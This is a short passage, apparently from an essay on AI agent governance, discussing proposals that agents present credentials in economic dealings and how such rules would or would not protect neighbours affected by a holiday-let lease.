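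They would therefore require agents to present credentials in economically significant dealings, and require businesses to check them or face penalties. They also suggest a lighter version limited to high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare, which would probably leave out lettings. Even the full version wouldn't bring the neighbours into Piotr's deal, because they can't check the credentials of an agent they have never heard of. If the standard entitles the neighbours to notice, the letting website could refuse to complete any lease with a holiday-let clause until Ms Hale's agent proves that they received it.
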